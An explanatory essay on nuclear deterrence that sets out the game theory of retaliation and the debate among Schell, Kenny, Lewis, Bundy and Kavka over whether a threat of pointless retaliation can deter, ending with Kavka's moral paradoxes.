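# Nuclear deterrence and the paradox of pointless retaliation

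## First strikes, second strikes and credible threats

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that there were about 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. Russia and the United States hold almost 86 percent of them. About 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert.

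States with nuclear weapons hope never to fire them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated most conflicts as a kind of bargaining and described a theory of deterrence as a theory of the "skillful nonuse" of military force. The aim is to persuade an enemy that restraint serves its own interest.

A state retaliates after the attack it wanted to prevent has happened. Retaliating cannot bring back the dead, and it may make things worse for the survivors. If the enemy can work this out in advance, the threat loses some, or perhaps all, of its force. The writer Jonathan Schell built a well-known case against deterrence on this, and strategists and philosophers have disagreed for decades about how much it proves.

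### Striking first and striking back

In this section, the attacker is the side that may strike first, and the defender is the side that threatens to retaliate. A first strike is the nuclear attack that opens the exchange, and it is "all-out" if it destroys the defender's society. A second strike is the defender's retaliation with its surviving weapons.

It is hard to make a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) attacked the assumption, held by many commentators in the 1950s, that any two nuclear-armed states would automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their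 targets. He put the chance of one of the bombers surviving at about one in a million, even if they were spread over ten sites in extremely strong shelters.

Deterrence depends on how much of the arsenal could still reach and destroy its targets after a first strike, not on the total number of warheads. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. The attacker can also watch how well the defender performs at each hurdle and choose to strike when that performance is poor.

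Silos and submarines help a force survive an attack. A hardened silo is an underground launcher strong enough that an enemy must land a warhead close by to destroy the missile inside. A submarine survives because the enemy does not know where it is. When US Secretary of Defense McNamara gave his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in September 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground, 656 missile launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, most of them under the sea at any moment, and about 600 long-range bombers (McNamara, 1967).

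In the speech, McNamara said these forces had to provide an assured-destruction capability, which he defined as a "highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage" on any aggressor, even after a surprise first strike. He called damage unacceptable if it left the aggressor's society no longer viable. He estimated that 400 of the 2,200 weapons on alert, each averaging more than a megaton, would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He defined "first-strike capability" as the ability not merely to attack first but to eliminate the other side's second-strike forces, which would leave that side unable to deter an attack.

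The figures were less firm than they look. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, McNamara first set the requirement at 25 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and two-thirds of industry, then lowered it to 20 to 25 percent and one half. The blog also quotes McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, who thought that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large. McNamara could not have shown that strategy required that number.

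States are still working to make their nuclear forces more survivable. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China has also refitted its missile submarines with longer-range missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may now keep a few warheads, perhaps up to 34, with operational forces. They think the apparent purpose of these changes, and of an early-warning system that China is developing, is a stronger second strike.

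McNamara said that a potential aggressor must believe both that the capability is real and that the American will to use it is unwavering. Concrete silos and submarines meet only the first condition, because they can protect missiles but don't show that anyone would fire them.

### Allies and small provocations

The will to retaliate is easiest to believe in when a country threatens to answer an all-out attack on itself, and harder to believe in when the attack would fall on an ally. Strategists call the use of nuclear threats to protect allies extended deterrence. Ford (2026), in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, recalls the Cold War question of whether the Americans would really risk Chicago to save Hamburg. The French president Charles de Gaulle thought they would not, and such doubts helped push France to build its own arsenal.

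France now faces the same question about protecting its own allies. In 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which French nuclear-armed aircraft can disperse deep into the continent, much as French submarines already hide in the oceans. Ford accepts that dispersal makes the aircraft harder to destroy, but he sees nothing in it to convince Russia that France would risk Paris for Tallinn or Warsaw. The American guarantee is also under new strain. In *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, Fix and Fiott (2026) warn that US disengagement from Europe could undermine the guarantee's credibility. RUSI's *NATO 3.0*, however, describes how US officials keep assuring allies that the nuclear commitment has not changed.

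Allies may also be harder to convince than enemies. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, held that deterring the Soviets took only 5 percent credibility, while reassuring the allies took 95 percent. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) quotes this claim and disputes it.

Small provocations raise a similar doubt. Schelling uses massive retaliation against minor encroachments as an example of a threat that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, before the event or after it. *National Security Strategy*, a course of university lectures (Slantchev, 2014), describes how an attacker can exploit this with salami tactics, a series of steps each too small to trigger the threatened response. In its example, the Soviet Union sends advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades to Berlin, then a division to keep things calm after border incidents, and then cuts the corridor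 to West Berlin, while the defender remains unsure whether an invasion has begun.

### The attacker and the defender as a game

A small game models the problem precisely. The attacker moves first and either holds back or strikes. If it strikes, the defender sees the attack and then chooses whether to retaliate. The payoffs measure how much each side values each outcome, and X and Y are both positive.

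| What happens | Attacker gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker holds back | 0 | 1 |
| The attacker strikes; the defender does not retaliate | 1 | 0 |
| The attacker strikes; the defender retaliates | −X | −Y |

The harm from the first strike is the fall from 1 to 0 in the defender's column. The zero is only the scale's reference point and does not mean that the strike did no harm.

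Let X be 9, so that retaliation would hurt the attacker nine times as much as an unpunished attack would benefit it. The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back to the start. The defender chooses last. Once attacked, it gets 0 by doing nothing or −Y by retaliating. Since Y is positive, it does nothing. The attacker foresees this, so it compares 0 for holding back with 1 for an unpunished strike, and it strikes.

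That reasoning does not depend on X. The answer would be the same if X were nine million, because the attacker never expects to incur it. A defender in this position cannot make its threat credible by building bigger bombs.

Deterrence looks more promising if we analyze the game using Nash equilibrium. A strategy is a complete plan, covering even choices that the player may never have to make, and a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. Suppose the defender's plan is "always punish an attack" and the attacker's is "hold back". The attacker would get −9 by striking, so it has no reason to change. The defender gets 1, and would get 1 under any other plan, because the attacker holds back and the defender never has to decide whether to retaliate. Since neither side can gain by switching, this is a Nash equilibrium in which deterrence succeeds.

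But the defender would abandon its plan to retaliate as soon as an attack came. As Slantchev explains, the Nash test requires only that plans be optimal at the beginning of the game. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be best at every point of the game, including points that are never reached. When the defender must decide, retaliating yields −Y and doing nothing yields 0, so "always punish an attack" fails this test, as does the peaceful equilibrium that depends on it. The equilibrium that passes is the one obtained by backward induction, in which the attacker strikes and the defender does not retaliate.

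In *Some introductory notes on game theory*, Powell applies the same analysis to the American doctrine of massive retaliation. The Soviet Union may challenge the status quo. If it does, the United States either submits, for a payoff of −8, or launches a nuclear attack, which gives both countries −10. The threat again supports a Nash equilibrium in which the Soviet Union makes no challenge, but Powell rejects that equilibrium as an unreasonable solution because the United States would do better to submit than to attack.

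The game is not a forecast that nuclear states will attack one another, because its solution assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and can count on the other to pick the better option when the time comes. No real attacker has that assurance. Schelling warned that results based on rational behaviour could prove a good approximation of reality or a caricature. The game has a narrower use, which is to show that anyone who thinks the threat of retaliation deters has to say which of the game's assumptions is false, or how the defender can change the payoffs.

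### What retaliation costs the defender

Y stands for the further loss that retaliation brings the defender, beyond the damage from the first strike. The most obvious component is another round of attacks, and Powell's model assumes that the Soviet Union answers an American attack in kind. Y also includes fallout that drifts back, the lost chance of a negotiated halt and, if the defender cares about the people on the other side, the harm of killing them.

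The size of Y depends on what the defender still has to lose. After a strike on an ally, the defender's own cities are intact, and retaliation puts all of them at risk. After an all-out first strike, the defender has little left to protect, and Y may be small. Powell's numbers allow a rough comparison for lesser provocations. On the scale of the table above, where the defender loses one unit by giving in, Y is 0.25 in his massive-retaliation game. His second example includes a limited Soviet challenge, in which the United States loses only 4 if it submits but still loses 10 in a nuclear war. Y is then 1.5 on the same scale, because less is at stake and the added loss from retaliating is larger in proportion to it.

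Only the sign of Y affects the solution of the game, though. If Y is positive, however small, the defender does nothing after an attack. If Y were zero, the defender would be indifferent between retaliating and doing nothing, and the peaceful equilibrium would pass Selten's test. A defender that wanted revenge badly enough would have a negative Y. It would retaliate, and an attacker facing a loss of 9 would hold back.

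### Commitments, intentions and bluffs

A defender with a positive Y can try to change the game before it starts by making a commitment, an arrangement that removes or penalizes the option of not carrying out a threat. If the defender no longer has the option of doing nothing, the attacker would get −9 by striking, so it holds back and the defender gets 1.

A partial commitment can also work. Schelling showed this with games in which a player attaches a penalty to its own failure to act. Suppose the defender arranges to lose an amount C, in reputation for instance, if it does not retaliate. After an attack, it loses C if it does nothing and Y if it retaliates, so it retaliates whenever C is greater than Y. A smaller penalty is useless, because the attacker can see that the defender would rather accept it than retaliate. If the penalty is large enough and the attacker knows about it, the attacker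 is deterred and the defender loses neither C nor Y.

American troops in Cold War Europe served partly as a commitment of this kind. By Slantchev's account they could not have won a land war against the Red Army. But a Soviet invasion would have had to go through them, and the United States was very unlikely to accept tens of thousands of American deaths calmly, whatever it felt about Europe. (Schelling also explored threats that carry only a chance of punishment, which ask less of the defender's resolve.)

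A conditional intention is an intention to do something if a particular event happens. A defender that intends to retaliate if attacked has one, whether or not it has bound itself to follow through. Intentions can change, and a government that fully intended to retaliate may see no point in it once the missiles have landed. A commitment is supposed to hold even then.

A deterrent threat is an announcement that the defender will respond with harm if the other side takes a stated action. The threat is sincere if the defender has that conditional intention, and a bluff if it does not. Schelling describes several ways to bluff. The defender can pretend that retaliation would do it little harm, pretend to believe this mistakenly, or pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the damage to itself.

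A threat is credible if its target expects the other side to carry it out, whether or not the threat is sincere. In the game, the attacker knows the defender's payoffs, so it believes only threats that the defender would want to carry out when the time came. Outside the game, it has to guess. A bluffer whom the attacker believes gets 1, the same as a sincere defender whom it believes. If the attacker doesn't believe a sincere defender, the defender suffers the first strike, retaliates as threatened, and gets −Y.

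## The argument that retaliation would serve no purpose

Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, reached the game's bleak solution in ordinary prose, without payoffs or equilibria. He was a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, writing when members of the Reagan administration talked about nuclear war as survivable. According to The New Republic, Vice President George H. W. Bush claimed that such a war was "winnable", and T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told a journalist that Americans would survive if they had enough shovels. Schell thought this was fantasy, but he aimed his logical case at the strategists who agreed with him that nobody could win.

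### Schell's argument

Schell took McNamara's assured destruction as the standard form of the doctrine. He knew that neither superpower had adopted a pure version of it, since both also planned to limit the damage to themselves and to destroy the other side's weapons. But he thought both still relied on deterring a first strike by threatening a devastating second one.

Before nuclear weapons, as he saw it, deterrence had no logical problem. A state with a strong army deterred its neighbours because it was ready to fight, and to try to win, if they invaded. Schell borrowed a metaphor from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, in which the threat of force is credit and victory in battle is the cash payment behind it. An invaded country had an obvious reason to do what it had threatened to do. Schell asked what the cash payment behind a nuclear threat could be. He did not number his steps,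 but they run roughly like this:

1. A second-strike force exists only to prevent a first strike.
2. Nobody can win a nuclear war, so the hope of victory cannot give the force another purpose.
3. Once the first strike has landed, it is too late to prevent it, and retaliation has no purpose left.
4. A threat that the defender would have no purpose in carrying out is not credible.
5. A threat that is not credible does not deter, so the theory gives neither side a reason not to strike first.

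Schell called the doctrine "self-cancelling". He imagined leaders whose country has just been annihilated. They sit in underground shelters, or in command planes with nowhere to land, and still control missiles, bombers and submarines. National security cannot be their motive for firing, because their nation no longer exists. They cannot claim to be defending other peoples either, because their strike might finish off the human species.

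Schell's argument requires retaliation to be worse than doing nothing. If it were merely pointless, Y would be zero, and the peaceful equilibrium would survive. Schell considers it worse because it would endanger everyone else on Earth. Commanders who cared only about a country that no longer existed would have no reason either to fire or to hold back.

He also argued that officials seldom discuss this because deterrence depends on the enemy believing that the defender is willing to retaliate. A government that admitted retaliation was senseless would undermine its own deterrent.

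### Mad or lying

The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, put the same worry as a dilemma. He started from a British government pamphlet defending the country's nuclear weapons, according to which deterrence had worked because it would be "madness" for either side to attack the other. Suppose A tries to restrain B by threatening a nuclear attack, but also says that carrying out the threat would be mad. B must then think either that A means it and is mad, or that A is bluffing. Kenny asked how a threat from someone who is either mad or lying could give B a reason to do anything.

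In the government's defence, Kenny suggested that its officials may have meant only that it would be mad to *start* a nuclear war. He granted that retaliating is perhaps not quite as mad as attacking first and inviting annihilation. But he thought this helped little, because a country that had already suffered a nuclear attack would still not serve its own interests by retaliating, and would be morally little better than the first attacker.

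B does not have to settle the dilemma. B can believe that A is either mad or lying without knowing which, and if a mad A would destroy B's cities, even a modest chance that A is mad is a reason for caution. Kenny says almost the same later in the book, where he writes that nuclear weapons deter because B cannot tell whether A would be mad enough to use them when the time came. His dilemma therefore makes it hard for governments to explain their policy in public as a rational plan, but it does much less to undermine the fear itself, which he thought was real on both sides.

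### Reputation

People often carry out threats that have already failed, and for good reason. A shopkeeper may spend more on lawyers to prosecute a thief than the stolen goods were worth, because doing so deters other thieves. A defender might likewise retaliate to deter other potential attackers, which would give the second strike a purpose that Schell left out.

Suppose the defender may face a series of attackers, who believe its threats only if it has always carried them out. Being believed is worth 1 in each encounter, the difference between peace and an unpunished attack. Let *d* be the chance, after each encounter, that there will be another. The defender's reputation is then worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*), and retaliation is worthwhile if Y is smaller than that. At *d* = 0.9 the reputation is worth 9, so the defender should accept any loss smaller than 9 to keep it.

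After an all-out first strike, *d* is zero or close to it, so the reputation is worth little or nothing and even a tiny Y outweighs it. The penalty C, which the defender in the earlier game stood to lose by failing to act, disappears along with the defender's future. Retaliation might teach other states that nuclear aggression brings no benefit, but only if somebody survived to learn the lesson, and Schell doubted that anyone would. Reputation is a good reason to answer small provocations and perhaps limited nuclear strikes, but it gives the leaders in Schell's shelters no reason to retaliate.

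### Winning, or at least not losing everything

Some strategists thought victory was possible. In *Victory is Possible*, Gray and Payne (1980) objected to treating nuclear war as Armageddon. They argued that a nuclear war could end in many different ways, and that officials who assumed nobody could survive one were planning so badly that they might make it true. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?*, quotes their view that the United States should plan to defeat the Soviet Union while keeping its own losses low enough to recover.

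Whether anyone can win a nuclear war depends on what "winning" means. Krepon traces the idea back to Paul Nitze, a US official who in 1956 proposed judging victory by comparing the two sides' positions after the war. *The Idea of Strategic Superiority*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a political definition, under which the United States wins if it attains its objectives and the Soviet Union does not. By either standard, one side might well win. But a country can finish ahead of its enemy and still lose nearly everything it was fighting for, which is the outcome Schell had in mind when he said victory was impossible.

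The war-fighting strategists had more in common with Schell than the titles of their work suggest. In a tribute to Gray for the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), Payne recalls that his co-author regarded a massive strike on Soviet society as immoral folly, even in reply to an attack. Gray wanted any American response to go beyond revenge by discouraging further escalation and limiting the destruction as far as possible, though he accepted that it might do neither. Like Schell, he thought retaliation under pure assured destruction would be pointless, but he drew the opposite lesson, that the United States should prepare a kind of retaliation that could serve a purpose.

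Schell's answer was that victory does not become possible just because the theory of deterrence requires it. Several thousand megatons would annihilate any country, whatever its strategists had planned. If victory were possible, nobody would have needed a strategy of deterrence.

That reply is strong against plans for a large exchange and weaker against plans for a small one, though even a small one could kill millions of people. Kenny cites Square Leg, a British government exercise whose planners assumed that bombs hit about five targets around the edge of London, such as Heathrow airport, but none fell on inner London. He quotes an estimate that such an attack would kill five million people in the London area within two months. Even allowing for the lower population density in much of eastern Europe, he expected a Western attack on military and economic targets there to kill tens of millions.

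Gray and Payne were right that the outcomes vary, and Schell treats them as if they did not. That variation is far from enough to show that the United States could achieve the recovery they hoped to plan for. But a defence of retaliation needs only a reasonable chance that a counterattack would leave things less bad than doing nothing.

### How the war begins

The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) thought that Schell had changed his assumptions halfway through the book. In the first two parts, Schell describes a devastated United States and does not much care how the war started, because he wants to show the worst that could happen. In the last part, where he attacks deterrence, he assumes that a single Soviet first strike caused the devastation. Wrong asked why Soviet or American leaders would start a war that way when they could aim at the silos and bombers that would otherwise be used against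 them. They would have to be crazy, he argued, to destroy everything else and leave those forces intact.

In *Partisan Review*, Wrong acknowledged that even a "surgical" first strike would kill ten or twenty million people, because the attacker would have to destroy the command centres in the enemy's capital. But he pointed out that American planners had doubted a threat against cities alone for years, independently of Schell's scenario. That was why they had long aimed missiles at Soviet missile bases and military installations as well as at cities and industry.

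Wrong has a good point about the scenario. If a country has lost its missile fields and its capital but still has most of its people, its leaders still have a population to protect. They might retaliate to reduce the next attack or to force the enemy to stop. But they also have far more to lose if the enemy strikes back, so a limited first strike strengthens the case both for and against retaliating. Wrong shows that Schell's case is extreme, but he leaves open what a defender would do in the likelier cases.

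Schell would probably have replied that a limited nuclear war would not stay limited. He thought the leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had assumed this, and had avoided hostilities at any level because they feared escalation. If he was right about them, they were deterred even though no one had solved the puzzle about the second strike.

### Lewis's argument from ignorance

David Lewis, who disliked optimistic war plans, gave the fullest reply to Schell's reasoning in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He was responding to a debate among philosophers about whether it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Lewis thought it could be, if such a case ever arose, and disagreed with David Gauthier, who held that a rational intention makes the later act rational too. But Lewis thought the puzzle had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that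 the United States actually practised.

Lewis compared the commander's case to a puzzle for Christians. The Devil offers to save seven other souls in exchange for yours. If you accept, you seem to be both a great hero and a damned soul. Lewis advised Christians not to bother working out which, because the case is bogus: in their own view, the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation. He argued that the case of a commander who *knows* that nothing is left but vengeance is bogus too.

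Lewis considered what the American president, or whoever was in command, would know after a large nuclear attack. The commander would know that there had been many explosions, roughly where some of them had been, and something about what had been destroyed, but less about what was left. He would find it hard to tell how powerful the explosions were, how close they had come to people and weapons, and which had gone off at ground level, and he would probably not know which way the winds were blowing. Even with a perfect list of the explosions, he could not be sure whether hunger, plague, despair and economic collapse would kill more people than the blast and fallout had. He would therefore be far from knowing whether he still had a country to protect.

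He would know just as little about how to protect it. Perhaps he should surrender. But a counterattack might destroy enemy missiles still in their silos, as well as whatever would let the enemy dominate the world afterwards. Responding in kind might also be the best hope of stopping the war before everything was lost. But Lewis also warned that a counterattack could provoke further strikes and would kill vast numbers of people who had no say in their government's decisions. If the country was already doomed, it would do all this for nothing.

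He concluded that a counterattack *might well* be right, as the best gamble for someone who could not know how things would turn out. He illustrated this sense of "right" with an example in which you have locked the only supply of medicine for an epidemic in a safe and forgotten the combination. The sensible thing is to look for a safecracker, even if that takes a week you can hardly spare. It would be better to dial the correct combination, but you don't know it, so nobody could blame you for not dialling it.

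Suppose a counterattack has a chance *q* of helping by an amount G, and otherwise does harm H. The gamble is worth taking if *q*G is greater than (1 − *q*)H. If the possible gain is four times the possible harm, *q* has to be above one in five. Lewis gave no such numbers and would have distrusted them, because he doubted that anyone could measure the values at stake on one scale. The inequality still shows what he changed in the argument. Schell's defender knows that Y is positive, but Lewis's defender doesn't know its sign, and neither does an attacker who tries to reason backwards from the defender's last choice.

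Lewis also supposed that American commanders intend to counterattack only if it would be right, and only on a scale that would be right, so they intend nothing they ought not to do. He thought this intention would deter well. Even an attack aimed only at unfired missiles would destroy much more than the missiles, because the Soviet Union had placed its weapons near other things. An enemy would also hate to lose those weapons just after making the United States furious, and could never be sure that angry commanders would keep to their calm intentions. Lewis added that the far smaller American arsenal of the late 1940s had been enough to deter Stalin.

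This last piece of evidence is weaker than the rest. In an article that Kenny quotes, McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, made the general point that the Soviet Union had not used force against NATO since the alliance was founded, but that nobody can prove nuclear weapons were the reason. Stalin may never have meant to do what the weapons are credited with preventing.

Lewis's argument from ignorance is stronger, but he did not discuss one weakness, which is that some of the ignorance would pass. A commander with submarines at sea does not have to fire on the first day, and within a few weeks he would know much more about whether his country had survived. By then a strike on the enemy's unfired missiles might come too late to help. So he could act in ignorance while there was still something to gain, or wait until he knew that only vengeance was left. Lewis is convincing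 about the first hours, which are probably the hours an attacker would worry about most, but he is less convincing when he claims that no commander could ever knowingly face the choice.

Lewis knew that he sounded like Gray and Payne, who also wanted only useful retaliation. But he thought they were wrong to doubt that deterrence was reliable, since people had decades of experience of it, and wrong to trust scenarios for nuclear war, of which people had almost none. He distrusted every such scenario, whether optimistic or pessimistic. He would not speak of victory, and said only that nobody could be confident that every outcome would be as bad as total destruction.

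### The all-out salvo

Kenny and the philosopher Gregory Kavka thought that Lewis had only postponed the problem. Even if a limited attack might deserve a limited and useful reply, the two sides would still need a reason to keep the war limited, and the obvious one is that each fears an all-out attack on its cities. The smaller threats therefore all seem to depend on a threat to answer an all-out salvo with another, and carrying out that threat would be useless vengeance if anything would.

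In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny turned this into a criticism of anyone who defends limited nuclear strikes. Such people say that the Soviet Union would probably not answer a limited Western strike by destroying Western cities. When asked why not, they have to say that the Soviets would fear for their own cities. But they also say that a Western attack on Soviet cities would be immoral and that they are not threatening one, so they are relying on a threat that they claim not to make.

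Lewis agreed that an all-out reply to an all-out salvo could only be vengeance, but he had two answers. First, a commander who received such a salvo could not recognise it as one. He would see a terrible attack of unknown size and would launch a counterattack in the hope of achieving something. That hope might be false, and the counterattack might only avenge the dead, but he would never have *intended* useless vengeance. Second, if American leaders did intend it, Lewis said they were wrong, because they did not need that intention. The prospect of a counterattack that its senders believed to be useful was frightening enough, even to an enemy considering the worst attack it could make.

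An obvious objection is that the United States had plans for exactly this kind of salvo, which planners called "massive attack options". Lewis warned against inferring intentions from plans. Planners draw up more options than they need to avoid having too few, and the frightening ones help to deter even if no president would choose them, because an adversary can't tell which options a president would reject.

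Kenny's argument is stronger here. He pointed out that an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time a president would have to confirm where the attack came from, estimate the damage and choose a response. In earlier wars, cabinets had months to reconsider their peacetime plans. In a nuclear war, he argued, the plans and attitudes people already had would largely determine what happened. A commander with a few minutes and a list of prepared options is more likely to pick from the list than to weigh one grave uncertainty against another, as the commander Lewis imagined would, so the contents of the list matter a great deal.

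That makes Lewis's picture of the retaliators less reassuring morally. But it gives little support to Schell's argument, because an attacker who expects a hurried president to use a prepared plan has good reason to fear retaliation.

Whether real deterrence is paradoxical depends partly on the same question of knowledge. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* bases its paradoxes on a case in which the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Lewis claims that no real commander could know that they had such reasons.

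### Existential deterrence

Bundy went further than Lewis and argued that the defender's intentions hardly matter. He used the term "existential deterrence" for the fear that comes from the weapons' existence rather than anything a government has announced about them. He wrote that this kind of deterrence is strong as long as each side has very large numbers of thermonuclear weapons that could survive the strongest first strike, and that it depends on "uncertainty about what could happen".

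If Bundy is right, governments can stop looking for a convincing reason to retaliate. Lewis praised him for insisting on how little anyone knows about nuclear war, and joked that anyone with an arsenal like America's has no trouble looking scary.

Kenny accepted most of this as a description. He noted that the deterring side is uncertain too. British voters and ministers do not know what their prime minister would do, and an American president does not know what he himself would order. Leaders can keep the enemy guessing without a firm intention to retaliate, as long as they do not rule it out.

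But a nuclear state does have to avoid ruling out retaliation. Its weapons frighten an enemy because someone might fire them, and Kenny doubted that they would still deter if the state announced that it would never do so. A secret decision never to fire would be safer, but it could leak. Existential deterrence therefore requires a real possibility of retaliation, though not a rational plan for it. Bundy's condition that the weapons must survive a first strike is also hard to meet, given the hurdles Wohlstetter identified.

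### How sure the attacker has to be

The strongest objection to Schell's conclusion is his own concession that it was "really an open question" whether the leaders of nobody would retaliate. A few pages later he wrote that revenge, or the unpredictability of events once a nuclear war has begun, could take the place of the missing motive. He also thought that the leaders of both superpowers held back partly out of plain horror at what a nuclear attack would do.

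If the question is open to Schell, it is also open to the attacker. Even if the defender would have no reason to retaliate after a first strike, an attacker who counts on no retaliation must be confident that the defender will see that retaliation is useless, that it will act on that judgment during the worst crisis in its history, and that everyone else able to fire will hold back too. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each condition and treats them as independent, it is only about 86 percent sure of all three. If retaliation would follow in four out of five of the remaining cases, its probability is about 11 percent.

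In the game, retaliation can deter the attacker even when it is unlikely. Let *r* be the probability of retaliation. If the attacker strikes, it gets 1 if the defender does not retaliate and −X if the defender does, so its expected payoff is 1 − *r*(1 + X). If it holds back, it gets 0. Striking is therefore worse whenever *r* is greater than 1/(1 + X). With X = 9, the threshold is 0.1, and at *r* = 0.2 the attacker's expected payoff from striking is −1.

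| Harm that retaliation does to the attacker (X) | Probability of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.5 |
| 4 | above 0.2 |
| 9 | above 0.1 |
| 99 | above 0.01 |

The size of X made no difference in the original game, but it matters a great deal once the attacker has any doubt about the defender's response. A defender with an extremely destructive arsenal can then deter with a threat that it would very likely not carry out. Such a threat is not credible in the strict sense, because its target does not expect the defender to carry it out, but it still deters. Schell's fifth step, from "not credible" to "does not deter", therefore fails even if all his earlier steps are right.

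Still, the threshold is this low only if the attacker is content with peace. Schell worried about crises in which one side fears that it is about to lose its own forces. Suppose the attacker expects −4 from holding back, because it thinks the other side may strike first. With X still at 9, it now strikes unless *r* is above 0.5. So a small chance of retaliation can deter a government that is only tempted by an unpunished attack, but may not deter one that fears being attacked first.

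Kenny agreed that a mere risk of catastrophe is enough to make a rational government hold back. But a state can pose that risk only if the people in its chain of command are willing to fire when ordered, and Kenny objected to this willingness on moral grounds. He admired the military profession and thought it horrible that a good serviceman now had to be ready to commit murder on a gigantic scale.

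## Kavka's three moral paradoxes

Kenny objected to a state of mind, the readiness to kill millions. A missile officer who is ready to do this may never get the order, and his readiness may be part of the reason. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) asked whether it can be right to have such an intention. Schelling and other strategists had already noticed that a defender can gain from being irrational, having fewer options or knowing less. Kavka treated deterrence as a moral problem and found three further paradoxes, by which he meant claims that seem absurd but are supported by convincing arguments.

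### Special Deterrent Situations

Kavka imagines a nation, N, that faces a rival superpower. N believes that the threat of nuclear retaliation is its only reliable protection against attack, or against blackmail that would let the rival dominate the world. It is confident that a sincere threat will work but fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. N also knows that it ought not to retaliate if the rival destroyed it in a surprise attack. Retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from ruling the postwar world. But it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

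Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. It probably has to intend, conditionally, to inflict harm on innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. That intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the threatened harm are both very large and roughly equal, or the threatened harm is smaller.
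4. If the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to inflict the harm.

The situation arises only if the attacker would probably see through a bluff, so that the defender has to *intend* the harm and not merely threaten it. A successful bluff deters just as well as a real intention, so a defender who could safely bluff would have no need to intend anything wrong, and the moral problem would disappear. A bluff might fail because the defender is a poor liar or a group that has to make decisions collectively, or because the attacker is shrewd and knows the defender well.

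Kavka thought bluffing would usually be promising, so few real cases would qualify. But he noted that writers on strategy, such as Herman Kahn, often claimed that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender intends to retaliate. If they were right, the superpowers may have been in N's position. Even if nobody ever is, a moral principle that fails in a possible case can be relied on only as long as that case never comes up.

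In his 1987 book, Kavka changed the condition about the size of the harms. He now required that a utilitarian comparison, which counts probabilities as well as harms, clearly favour having the intention to retaliate. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. The chance of an attack is 50 percent without the intention and 2 percent with it, but with the intention, an attack would certainly bring retaliation. Expected deaths are then 50 million without the intention and 4 million with it.

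More generally, suppose an attack would kill *D* people, retaliation would kill *S* more, and the intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from *a* to *b*. The intention saves lives on average if *aD* is greater than *b*(*D* + *S*). When *D* and *S* are equal, it must cut the chance of an attack by more than half.

### A premise about catastrophes

The argument also needs a moral premise, which Kavka calls his normative assumption. When a very great deal of utility is at stake, such as the lives of a very large number of people, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, even if other moral considerations point the other way. Kavka did not want to rely on a premise that only utilitarians would accept, so he restricted it:

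- It applies only when the stakes are great harms. Great benefits do not count.
- It applies only if people will probably suffer serious injustice unless the agent acts.
- It applies only if acting brings, at most, a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people.

Limiting the premise to great harm and serious injustice brings it close to the views of philosophers such as Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel, who treated some moral rules as nearly absolute but acknowledged that preventing a catastrophe might justify an exception. The limit on risk is meant for absolutists, who think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. An absolutist can refuse ever to bomb a city and still accept a small risk of doing so one day.

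Kavka admitted that his paradoxes do not arise for absolutists who think it is always wrong to intend a wrong act, to make oneself less virtuous on purpose, or to deliberately risk doing evil.

### Right to intend, wrong to do

Most people seem to believe that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle. He thought it seemed so obvious that philosophers rarely argued for it, though he found it, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Kant, Bentham and others. Someone who plans a murder, and fails only because the victim has a fatal heart attack first, seems as bad as a murderer. A conditional intention does not seem any better. If a man resolves to kill his neighbour the next time the neighbour insults him, and the neighbour happens to stay polite, the man is about as bad as if he had been insulted and carried out the killing.

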